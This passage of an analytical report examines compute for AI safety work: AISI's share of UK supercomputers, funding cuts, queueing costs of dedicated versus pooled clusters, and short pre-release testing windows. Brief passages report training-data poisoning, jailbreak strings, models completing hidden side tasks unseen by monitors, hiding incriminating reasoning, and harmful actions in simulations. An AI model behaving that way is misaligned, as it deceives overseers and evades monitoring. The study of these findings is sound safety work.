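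The operator's ordinary rules also suit AISI's work poorly. In its *Resource Management Model*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing expects every project to spread its allocation evenly over time, because using a year's worth in one month would be unfair to others, but tests of new models come in bursts. If AISI had 1.2 million accelerator-hours a year (an invented figure), an even share would be 100,000 a month, and a week of tests on 1,000 accelerators would take 168,000. The centre does favour quick access to small amounts of computing over keeping the whole machine busy, which would help with small experiments.

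Administrators can suspend or cancel jobs to protect the service. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* promise no particular performance or uptime, allow the university to turn the machine off, and limit the university's liability to £1,000 in most cases. They also forbid work above OFFICIAL, the lowest level of British security classification, so AISI would have to run any tests classified above that level elsewhere. AISI may have negotiated better terms, but a safety team with only these standard terms would have a weak claim to computing time in a shortage.

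Other users also have strong claims on the same machine. The roadmap guarantees a second dedicated track to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that each company the unit supports can receive up to a million accelerator-hours. Isambard-AI's 5,448 accelerators can supply at most 47.7 million hours a year, so 48 full awards used in the same year would exceed its capacity. The government also plans to use AIRR in emergencies, such as threats to public health or security, but the roadmap doesn't specify whose work would stop.

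Isambard-AI had had close to 4,000 users by August 2026, and every call for applications had drawn requests for more time than was available, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. The article's highlights include two AISI projects. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute and found that a few hundred corrupted documents in the training data were enough to compromise a language model. The other examined how descriptions of AI in a model's training data affect its later behaviour. AISI has evidently received useful time on the machine, but heavy demand from other users doesn't show how much of its own track AISI uses or whether others can borrow the rest.

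### Priority in a pool that shrank

In August 2024 the UK's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that its Conservative predecessor had announced less than a year before. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that £800 million of this was for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh, where the university had already spent £31 million on a building to house it. The other £500 million was for AIRR. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports that a further £300 million already in place for AIRR survived.

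Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the cancelled Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it. The Conservatives replied that the department had been likely to underspend its budget that year. Either way, a public announcement had led the university to put up a building for a computer that had no funding.

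AISI kept its priority throughout, but about four-fifths of the £1.6 billion that the government had planned to spend on the computers was cut. The cut didn't require anyone to take a machine from AISI or overrule its claim. A safety team guaranteed a tenth of a common pool would also be vulnerable if leaders cancelled an expansion it had planned around. But the team would lose no more than its proportion, and capability researchers would lose machines too, which gives leaders a reason not to cancel the expansion.

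The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *About* page still lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the "exascale supercomputing programme". An exascale computer, like the one once planned for Edinburgh, does at least a quintillion calculations a second. The figure fits the plans of 2023 better than the machines that exist. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, puts investment in the Bristol and Cambridge clusters at about £350 million by 2030, less than a quarter of AISI's figure.

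The government has since restored the money, at least on paper. Its 2025 roadmap commits up to £2 billion by 2030, including up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine, due in 2027, and more than £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold. The AIRR money probably matters more to AISI, because AISI's dedicated track is part of AIRR, while the Edinburgh machine will replace a general scientific computer. Growing twentyfold in five years means doubling about every 14 months, which is less than half as fast as the developer grows in Gan's model.

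*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial answer to a question in Parliament, gives AIRR's size in April 2026 as 5,448 Nvidia accelerators in Bristol and 1,024 Intel ones in Cambridge, the same as in July 2025. The first expansion came in Cambridge. *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (insideHPC, 2026) reports that the government spent £36 million to increase the centre's computing power sixfold with newer AMD chips. The new machine, Zenith, opened in June 2026. Cambridge University Hospitals described it as Dawn's replacement, but the University of Cambridge lists both as part of AIRR. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications from the national research funder, UKRI, offers first-time users Zenith but not Dawn. The operators in Bristol are planning a successor to Isambard-AI, but its size will depend on investment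 and power supply.

### What Nvidia's pledge adds

In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years. It will supply the computing through British cloud companies and give no cash. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the companies and terms are not yet settled.

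AISI may get none of the $250 million in computing resources that Nvidia has pledged. EconoTimes and The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) both name university groups as beneficiaries: BOLD (led by Oxford), SOFAIR (led by University College London) and Imperial College London. The summary at the top of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) says that Nvidia is supporting AISI, but the body of the article mentions only the institute's good reputation.

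How much computing the gift provides depends on how Nvidia prices it. At an assumed $2.50 per accelerator-hour, $50 million would buy 20 million hours a year, enough to run nearly 2,300 accelerators around the clock, or about two-fifths of Isambard-AI. At $5 it would buy half as much. Because the promise is in dollars rather than named machines, it would also buy more if computing got cheaper. British ministers can't cut this money to balance their budget, which makes it a useful second source for safety researchers. But Nvidia can still set terms that suit it, and it sells chips to the developers whose models these researchers study.

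### Comparing the cases

| | US weapons computers | US open-science computers | US weather backup | AISI's track in AIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take capacity away | NNSA's leaders, or Congress through the budget | The Department of Energy and the centres' directors | The weather service, from its developers | Ministers, through the budget; operators, by stopping jobs |
| Whether they did | Sierra stayed on weapons work during the pandemic | Oak Ridge gave discretionary time to COVID-19 research | Yes, at failures and planned switches | Ministers shelved most of the pool's planned growth in 2024 |
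| Idle capacity | Only the weapons laboratories can use it | Probably little, because requests exceed supply | Developers use it, but must be ready to leave | Unclear for AISI; the pool as a whole is in heavy demand |
| Renewal | About every six years at Livermore | Frontier followed Summit after four years | The contractor upgrades machines during a long contract | Cambridge in 2026; Bristol still planning |

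The two strongest reservations of computing, for weapons and weather, protect work that is the whole purpose of the programme. If the weather service gave its main computer to researchers for a week, it could not issue forecasts, and the country would notice immediately. A safety team, by contrast, checks the project's main product and can delay it. Leaders who took the team's machines might get their model sooner, and the public would not notice that the team's experiments had not been run. The success of the American reservations is therefore weak evidence that a safety cluster would survive the same pressure.

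But weapons computing is also partly a form of checking. Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories must report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and a simulation may reveal an unwelcome fault. Leaders keep paying for the computers because no credible report is possible without them. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that no model advances without a safety case, an AI project's leaders would depend on the evaluators' computers in the same way. Alignment research lacks this protection because leaders can release a model on time without it.

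AISI's job is closer to that of a project's evaluation team, but it faces less pressure over its share of Isambard-AI. It competes for computing time with medical researchers and start-ups, and taking its hours away would not speed up any frontier developer's next model, whereas taking hours from the evaluation team in a centralised project would. Britain's closest parallel is the conflict between AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, since one department is responsible for both and has guaranteed each a share of the same pool. The roadmap doesn't rank the two guarantees, so in a shortage ministers would have to choose between testing AI and building a British AI industry.

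## What separation costs in idle machines and waiting

AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit draw on one pool of compute, so either could in principle use hours that the other left idle. If each had its own cluster, jobs could queue on one while machines on the other sat idle. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how much waiting this split causes.

### Four blocks against twenty

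Suppose a centralised project divides its machines into twenty equal blocks, and each job needs one whole block. The blocks are busy 80 percent of the time on average, and the safety teams submit a fifth of the work. The project could give the safety teams four blocks and the developers sixteen, or put everyone's jobs in one queue for all twenty. The load is 80 percent either way, so any difference in waiting comes from the split.

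The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the probability C that a new job finds every block busy. If there are c blocks, and the work would keep a of them busy on average, then

C = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + T), where T = (a^c/c!) · c/(c − a).

The average wait, measured in job lengths, is C/(c − a).

For the four safety blocks, a is 3.2. T is 21.8 and the other terms add up to 14.8, so C is 21.8/36.6, or 0.60. The average wait is 0.60/0.8, or about 0.75 of a job's length. For the pool, c is 20 and a is 16, so C is 0.26 and the average wait is 0.26/4, or about 0.06 of a job's length. If an average job takes a day, a safety job waits on average about 18 hours on the separate cluster and an hour and a half in the pool. The wait is shorter in the pool because one of its twenty blocks is usually free or about to become free.

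The developers gain much less from pooling. Their average wait falls from 0.10 to 0.06, because sixteen blocks already make a fairly large pool. To match the pool's short wait on their own machines, the safety teams would need six blocks instead of four, and those six would be idle 47 percent of the time. The two extra blocks would increase the project's hardware by a tenth.

All this assumes that the developers leave a fifth of the pool free, which they won't do near a deadline. In the table below, the safety teams' work stays at 3.2 blocks while the developers submit more and more work. Neither group has priority, and waits are measured in job lengths.

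| Load on the pool | Safety job's wait in the pool | Safety job's wait on four separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 98% | 2.24 | 0.75 |

At 95 percent utilization, the shared pool no longer has an advantage, and at 98 percent, safety jobs wait three times as long as they would on their own blocks. If developers submit more work than the pool can do, the queue grows without limit, even if the safety teams request no more compute than before.

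The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random and independently, that most are short and a few are long, and that each needs exactly one block. Safety tests instead come in rounds, which a small cluster handles less well. In the earlier example of a project with 100,000 accelerators, the safety teams use 5,000 steadily, run four week-long rounds of tests on 20,000, and do one thirty-day training run on 40,000. A separate cluster of 10,000 would leave 5,000 for the tests and the training run. Each round would then take four weeks, and the training run, if it could work on so few machines, would take 240 days. Together they would fill the cluster for 352 days of the year, so separation would cause long delays but leave almost no machines idle.

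Reclaim also breaks the assumption that jobs arrive independently, because stopped jobs go back into the queue. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) modifies the Erlang C formula to account for this. It also distinguishes queued jobs that will start once others finish from jobs that can't start on the cluster as configured, whose wait has no upper limit. For example, a safety job that needs five blocks couldn't start on a four-block cluster.

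### When a guaranteed share is as good as ownership

A guaranteed share gives the safety teams priority on four of the twenty blocks. If they can reclaim those blocks instantly, they always do at least as well as they would with four equal dedicated blocks, however much work the developers submit.

Under the guarantee, the safety teams could exactly follow the schedule they would use on four private blocks, because that schedule never needs more than four blocks and they can always have four. No job would have to start later than it would on private blocks. When the developers leave other blocks idle, some safety jobs can start early. If the developers then want a borrowed block back, the safety job on it returns to its place in the private schedule, and the teams are no worse off than if they had never borrowed.

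If the safety teams own their four blocks, lend them when idle, and borrow the developers' idle blocks on the same terms, the same jobs run at the same times as under a guaranteed share with instant reclaim. The share therefore doesn't mean longer waits than ownership, and ownership doesn't waste machines as long as the owner lends them.

A guaranteed share of a common cluster often gives a team less than a private cluster would. *HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "sharing safety" for a shared cluster's ability to satisfy any sequence of requests that a team's private cluster could have satisfied. It found that production clusters lacked this ability because teams reserved a number of GPUs, while their jobs needed GPUs that were close together. In one example, a job ran five times slower when its GPUs were in different machines. A team with a quota of four GPUs might find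 four free ones scattered among other teams' jobs, and would have to wait or run slowly even though nobody had exceeded a quota.

Zhao and colleagues report that this problem added as much as 1,000 minutes of queueing in three existing schedulers, and their slides give more than 8,000 minutes for a simulation under heavy load. Some users went back to private clusters. In the simulation, which covered 2,232 GPUs and eleven teams, two large teams with 37 percent of the quota would have waited less on their own machines. When they left, the other nine teams waited much longer.

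HiveD's remedy is to let each team reserve "cells", which are groups of GPUs at a set level of closeness, from a single GPU to a whole rack. The scheduler hands out a free cell of the right size, splits a larger one only if none is free, and rejoins the pieces when jobs finish. Zhao and colleagues proved that a team can always get the cells it has reserved, so long as the initial reservations fit the cluster. A centralised project could do the same by promising its safety teams, say, five groups of 2,000 linked accelerators instead of 10,000 accelerators anywhere.

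With equal blocks, the two arrangements still differ in how fast reclaim is and who carries it out. Owners can have their own staff stop borrowers' jobs, while a common pool relies on its central operators to do so. If those operators are slow or reluctant, a team promised instant reclaim has to wait as it would in an ordinary queue. Owners who lend through a scheduler run by the central operators face the same risk unless they keep the credentials to stop jobs on their own machines.

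### What it costs to take machines back

A stopped job loses the work it has done since it last saved its progress, plus the time it takes to restart. Suppose a borrower's job runs on 4,000 accelerators, saves every 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to restart. If the scheduler stops it without warning at a random moment, it loses 15 minutes of work on average. The restart brings the total loss to 35 minutes, or about 2,300 accelerator-hours (4,000 × 35/60).

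That is 2.4 percent of what a day-long test on the same machines would use, but more than half of what an hour-long test would use. The borrower gains from the loan if it keeps the machines for more than 35 minutes on average.

These timings are realistic. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) studied two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs in total, where larger jobs typically saved every hour and took roughly 5 to 20 minutes to restart. Hourly saving would raise the loss in the example to about 3,300 accelerator-hours. A warning helps only if it gives the job enough time to save. Kokolis and colleagues put the time for a save at about five minutes. Cloud companies may give as little as 30 seconds' notice, according to *GFS*, a study of scheduling at Alibaba (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

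Occasionally reclaiming machines from a large job adds little burden, because such jobs already have to cope with interruptions. At Meta, hardware and other failures stopped a 1,024-GPU job every 7.9 hours on average, so anyone running one needed software to save and resume it.

Reclaiming machines takes longer and loses more work when the incoming job needs many linked machines at once. Such a job can't begin on the first few that come free, and a job that loses some of its machines usually has to stop on all of them. Suppose the only suitable group of 4,000 accelerators is on loan to ten jobs, each of which uses 1,000 accelerators, 400 of them in the group. The scheduler must halt 10,000 accelerators to free 4,000, and the average loss rises from 2,300 accelerator-hours to 5,800. The new job also has to wait for the slowest of the ten to shut down.

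*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's scheduler evicts medium-sized jobs rather than the very largest ones, because restarting the largest takes a lot of machine time. Sometimes the scheduler can't place a job without stopping others, because the free chips are in the wrong arrangement. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in Microsoft's data from 2017, scattered free machines caused 98 percent of the delays for jobs on more than eight GPUs. Quota limits caused only 2 percent, so a larger quota would have done little for those jobs.

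If a project knows a large job is coming, it can let machines empty gradually instead of stopping anyone's job. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, simulated this for ByteDance using records of real jobs. Their scheduler had four hours' notice of a training job that needed more than 1,200 eight-GPU machines. It stopped placing long jobs on those machines and filled the gaps with jobs predicted to finish in time. Even so, cluster use fell from 90 percent to below 50 percent.

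If that cluster had 2,000 machines and emptied at a steady rate, the four hours wasted about 12,800 accelerator-hours. Stopping every job on 9,600 GPUs would have wasted 5,600, at 35 minutes per GPU. For scheduled safety tests, gradual emptying therefore disrupts borrowers less but may waste more than twice as much compute.

### How busy AI clusters are

The waste from separation also depends on how much idle capacity there is to lend. Studies measure this by allocation, the fraction of machines that the scheduler has assigned to jobs, and by utilisation, how hard the chips are working. A chip that somebody has booked and left idle is allocated but not utilised, and ordinarily nobody else can borrow it.

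Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded the activity of 319 GPUs at Princeton ten times a second for ten days in autumn 2024. The GPUs used 29 percent of their processing capacity, and half the jobs used less than 5 percent of their GPU's processors on average. Yet the median job for one GPU queued for nearly two hours, and the median job for several GPUs queued for two days. Only about a fifth of users' estimates of how long their jobs would take came within a factor of two. Princeton's researchers shared one cluster, so pooling by itself doesn't prevent long queues for underused machines.

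Fixed quotas can leave machines just as idle. *DeepShare* (2026) found average utilisation of 19.8 percent over a week on a university cluster of 219 GPUs, divided among twelve groups with monthly quotas. Groups used up their quotas in daytime bursts, and the machines sat idle between bursts. The cluster was less busy than Princeton's, but its users and hardware also differed, so the quotas may not explain the gap.

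Companies do better. Duan and colleagues report that in October 2024, Alibaba's scheduler had allocated 63 to 85 percent of the GPUs, depending on type, in a cluster of 10,365. But tasks needing eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours. By Wongpanich and colleagues' measure, jobs of every size at Google had all the chips they needed more than 95 percent of the time.

Two older industry studies reported very different levels of use. In 2017, the GPUs that Microsoft's scheduler had assigned to jobs were about 52 percent utilised. Meta's two research clusters averaged 83 and 85 percent utilisation in data that Kokolis and colleagues published in 2024.

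The closest match to a centralised project may be *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Jobs on 17 to 32 machines, mostly long training runs, had a median utilisation of 98.4 percent, while small jobs spent most of their time barely using their GPUs. In a frontier project, large training runs would probably leave little idle capacity for the safety teams to borrow. A separate safety cluster running small experiments would also look underused beside the training cluster, and leaders who wanted its machines could cite its low utilisation as a reason to take them.

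Borrowed machine time is also unreliable. Alibaba's scheduler evicted about half of all low-priority tasks over four weeks, with rates ranging from 2 percent at quiet times to 94 percent in the late morning. Duan and colleagues then built a scheduler that forecasts each group's demand and lends less capacity when its owners are likely to need it, which reduced evictions by a third. A project that knows its testing calendar could do much of this without a forecast.

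At Meta, a tenth of jobs on the larger cluster ended in preemption, and failures could set off further preemptions. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, preempting other jobs 548 times. Meta also protected every job from preemption for its first two hours. That rule is sensible for a research cluster, but it could make a safety team wait up to two hours for machines it had been guaranteed.

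### Owners who lend

Many universities combine ownership with pooling in condo clusters. A researcher buys machines with grant money, the computing centre installs them in a shared cluster, and other people may use them when the owner doesn't. The San Diego Supercomputer Center sets out its terms in *TSCC Condo*. Jobs that fit within an owner's purchase will start within eight hours. Jobs that spread onto other people's machines can run for eight hours, after which the centre may stop them at any time.

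Lending out idle machines can also pay for their upkeep. In San Diego, a machine with eight mid-range GPUs costs about $74,000, and university researchers pay nearly $26,000 more for installation and five years of operation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory waives operating costs for owners who let others use their machines when they are idle. A safety team could make a similar deal, trading idle hours for technicians and electricity from the project, but it would then depend on the project for both.

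A group that owns machines in a shared cluster may not control how they are reclaimed from other users. At the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the computing centre decides whether to interrupt those users by hand or automatically, according to UAF RCS's *Community Condo Model*. The owner's right to reclaim the machines may also end while they still work. At the University of South Florida, USF Research Computing's *Cluster allocation and priorities* lets contributors who share their machines preempt other users on them, but after four years the centre may move those machines into the open pool.

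Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, dropped a system that gave each member priority in turn less than nine months after the first turn began. Harrison's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption* explains that each turn lasted a week, during which the member's jobs could displace others within minutes. The priority at first covered 12 of the 13 machines. The consortium cut that to 6, partly because most jobs used only one machine, and in September 2025 it switched to fair-share scheduling. This broke no promise, because the members had set out to try different methods. But a safety team that rarely filled its reservation could lose it through similarly reasonable steps.

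Condo owners have little reason to fear the centre that runs their machines, because it doesn't compete with them for results and, in San Diego, they can take their hardware away when the five years are up. A safety team in a centralised project would have nowhere to take its machines. Condo owners have been able to lend their machines and still keep first claim on them in ordinary times, but they haven't had to defend that claim against leaders who badly wanted the machines for themselves.

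### Idle machines as insurance

Wongpanich and colleagues mention that operators may deliberately leave some machines underused so that high-priority jobs can start more easily. A project could do the same for urgent safety tests, and a rough calculation shows when this would be worth the unused capacity.

Suppose a project with 100,000 accelerators expects twenty urgent tests a year, each needing 4,000 accelerators (all these numbers are invented). Keeping 4,000 accelerators idle all year gives up 35 million accelerator-hours, or 4 percent of the project's compute. If the project lent them out instead and could reclaim them in half an hour, the delays to the tests would total ten hours over the year. Keeping the machines idle gives up 3.5 million accelerator-hours for each hour of delay it avoids, as much as stopping the whole project for 35 hours. The twenty reclaims would waste less than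 50,000 accelerator-hours.

If reclaiming machines took eight hours, as in San Diego, keeping machines idle would save 160 hours of waiting, but the whole project would lose about 2.2 hours of work for each hour saved. Even if all other work had to stop until a test began, the project would lose only one hour of work for each hour of delay. Keeping machines idle would therefore be worthwhile only if the delay were also dangerous, and the project would usually do better to work on reclaiming machines faster.

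The sums change if leaders sometimes refuse to honour the claim. Suppose they refuse one time in ten, each refusal delays a test by a week, and reclaiming the machines otherwise takes half an hour. Keeping machines idle would then save about 345 hours of delay a year, and the project would lose roughly one hour of work for each hour saved. Keeping them idle also changes what leaders have to do to stop a test, because the test starts unless somebody steps in. If the machines are on loan, the test can't start until another team's computing job is stopped, and that team may appeal to the leaders.

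However, leaders short of compute would look first to idle machines, which are the easiest to take before a test needs them because nobody's work stops. Machines on loan to small, interruptible jobs are less conspicuous, and the safety teams can limit the computing time lost when they reclaim them by choosing which jobs may borrow them. If those jobs must save every ten minutes and be able to restart in five, reclaiming 4,000 accelerators loses about 670 accelerator-hours on average.

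Monitoring is different because a half-hour gap can leave a model unwatched. If monitoring normally takes 1,000 accelerators, keeping another 200 spare would use 0.2 percent of the project's compute, a small share for protection against faults and sudden surges in use. A similar reserve could help with urgent tests. Many evaluations consist of thousands of separate tasks, so evaluators could load the model onto 400 idle accelerators and start immediately while the scheduler reclaimed the other 3,600.

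## Keeping up with the newest models and testing them safely

Evaluators who can start a test at once still need the newest weights, and accelerators that are able to run them.

### What a new model needs from the machines

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in the accelerators' memory. V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they fill 3.2 terabytes. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 40 of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and tests of dangerous abilities often involve long tasks with a lot of text.

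Evaluators with old chips could store each weight in one byte and use 20 A100s instead. But the A100 can't calculate in the 8-bit floating-point format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's successor, the H100, so software has to convert the weights back to a larger format as the model runs. Rounding the weights also changes some of the model's answers, so if the developers use the unrounded version, the evaluators are testing a slightly different model.

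The accelerators also exchange data constantly. An A100 machine joins eight of them with very fast links, but a model spread over five machines has to use the slower network between machines. Some of Nvidia's newer racks join 72 accelerators with fast links and have enough memory for several copies of V4 Pro. Memory speed matters too, because the accelerators read the model's weights from memory again for each fragment of text it writes. Nvidia's H200 reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as the A100, so a test that takes a week on H200s could take more than two weeks on the same number of A100s.

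Developers tailor the software that runs a model to particular chips. If a project builds its models on Google's TPUs, a safety team with Nvidia GPUs has to convert the weights, rewrite part of the code and check that the converted model behaves like the original. Security rules could also exclude old machines. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU that could shield a model's weights from the machine's operators, so a project that required this protection couldn't put its newest weights on older A100s.

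Alignment researchers need far more memory than evaluators, because they change models as well as run them. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes per weight, so retraining all of V4 Pro would take 25.6 terabytes, the memory of 320 A100s. Some methods use less memory by training only a small set of extra weights, but they don't always show what full retraining would do. Even a model's developer can run short of suitable machines. DeepSeek said at launch that it could serve V4 Pro only on a very limited scale because it lacked high-end computing.

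### How a fixed cluster shrinks

Suppose a project with 100,000 accelerators gives its safety teams a cluster of 20,000 and never enlarges it. The project's total doubles every six months, as in Gan's model. After 18 months it has 800,000 accelerators, and the safety teams' share has fallen from 20 percent to 2.5 percent. The teams can still do as much work as before, which is enough for experiments on small models. But if the compute needed to test each new model grows in proportion to the project's total, a round of tests that took one week at the start now takes eight.

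The simplest renewal rule gives the safety teams a fifth of every delivery. If they have S of the project's K accelerators and receive a fraction r of a delivery of D, their new share is (S + rD)/(K + D). This equals their old share, S/K, only when r = S/K. In the example, the safety teams would receive 20,000 accelerators in the first half-year, 40,000 in the second and 80,000 in the third, and end with 160,000.

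Retirements need their own rule. If the project scraps 100,000 old accelerators and 40,000 of them belong to the safety teams, those teams have lost 20,000 more than their fifth, so the project should give them 20,000 extra from the next delivery. If the project tops the safety cluster up to 20 percent only once a year, the share drops to 5 percent just before each top-up, whereas with quarterly top-ups it never falls below 14 percent.

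A rule giving safety teams a fifth of each chip delivery would also keep them from ending up mostly on the oldest machines, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did, because they would receive a fifth of the newest chips.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, runs a computing cluster for safety work and lends it free to outside researchers, mostly at universities. A CAIS web page gives the cluster's size as 256 Nvidia A100 chips, and Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* reports that an archived copy of the page from March 2023 gave the same number. But CAIS's technical documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists ten machines with eight A100s each, or 80 in all. Neither page is dated, so the cluster may have lost more than two-thirds of its chips, or one of the pages may be out of date. Both pages list A100s, and Nvidia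 has released at least two newer generations of chip since.

Eighty A100s have 6.4 terabytes of memory, and the weights of V4 Pro would fill half of it. Even 256 would be too few to retrain the model in full. The rules also favour small jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* limit jobs to 48 hours unless staff approve a longer run, and Slurm gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. In the weeks before conference deadlines, researchers may be unable to reserve GPUs at all. Competition among safety researchers can therefore cause shortages even on a cluster reserved entirely for safety.

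The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) bars work that improves general capabilities from its cluster, and researchers who stray from their approved projects can lose access. By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year, according to CAIS's *AISN #45*. But demand has exceeded the cluster's capacity, and CAIS now takes new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

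A research cluster can stay more current if someone keeps paying for new chips. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, opened its cluster in spring 2023 with 144 A100s and added 384 H100s that autumn. In March 2026 it announced another 424 H200s and 192 chips of a newer type, according to its *Kempner AI Cluster*. The number of accelerators slightly more than doubled in about two and a half years, while the developer's compute in Gan's model would have grown 32-fold. Kempner's newer chips are faster, but not by enough to close that gap.

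### Which findings carry over from older models

Most researchers who use CAIS's machines don't have the weights of the newest commercial models, yet some of their findings apply to those models. In 2023 a team supported by the cluster used small open models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, and the strings also worked on GPT-4. The 2025 study of corrupted training data by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and about 250 corrupted documents were enough to compromise each one. Nobody has shown that the number stays the same for a model a hundred times larger, but the result gives evaluators something specific to check.

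Arguments about risk can also carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic judged that most of its August case about the risks of earlier models still applied to Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, but it had to test the new model to reach that judgement (*System Card*, 2026).

Measurements of what a particular model can do carry over much less well to newer models. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. On one set of tasks it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, released in April, but on another it did no better. An evaluation team with only the April model could not have known which of its results to adjust. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in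 simulations, in about 30 percent of runs compared with about 80 percent.

Two checkpoints of the same model can also differ in capability. After testing Mythos Preview before its release, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks for testing cyberattacks.

Defences and ways of monitoring can also change between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra usually refused harmful requests phrased to get past earlier models. A team that had practised only on those models would have learned little about attacking Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to mention incriminating facts there. Monitors that read this reasoning may therefore catch less than tests on the predecessor would suggest.

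A safety team can still develop many of its methods on old chips and small models, provided it tries each one on the newest model before leaders rely on it.

### Days instead of weeks

Outside evaluators often get little time with the models they test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table gives some of these periods, along with METR's time on Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's system card.

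| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

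Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. That is twice as long as METR had for Mythos 5.1 and nearly seven times as long as AISI had for Opus 4.6. The table shows no steady decline in testing time, and companies often don't disclose it, but some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share a single connection with a usage limit and use up their requests before the testing period ends.

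The tests are getting larger. One of Anthropic's tests of how well Mythos 5.1 writes software exploits had 410 runs, most of them long. A second covered about 830 starting points in open-source software, and a third had 250 trials. Testing can also involve costs unrelated to compute. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

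More accelerators would shorten some of this work. Twice as many can finish a test of a thousand separate runs in about half the time, but they can't do much to speed up the design of a new experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the experiments to take significant time. METR based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on benchmark scores, written answers and an interview that Anthropic provided, and ran only a few tests of its own. In cases like these, getting a model two weeks earlier would help evaluators more than having twice as many accelerators.

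Outside evaluators face these difficulties, and a centralised project's own evaluators should have fewer of them. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and internal staff don't need to share a capped connection. But they would still have to work to a release date, and leaders who controlled the weights could hand them over late.

### Whether evaluators test the model that people use

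Anthropic's published results come from the final version of each model unless it states otherwise. Outside testers receive different versions, some with training against harmful answers and some without. Testing these versions helps show what a model could do if somebody removed its safeguards, but not how well the finished product resists misuse.

AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of what The Decoder describes as a configuration issue. OpenAI tested the repair itself and found that it worked, and the public had to rely on that result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, safety filters on Claude Fable 5 refused some of the testers' prompts and sent others to an older model, so the scores were partly those of the older model.

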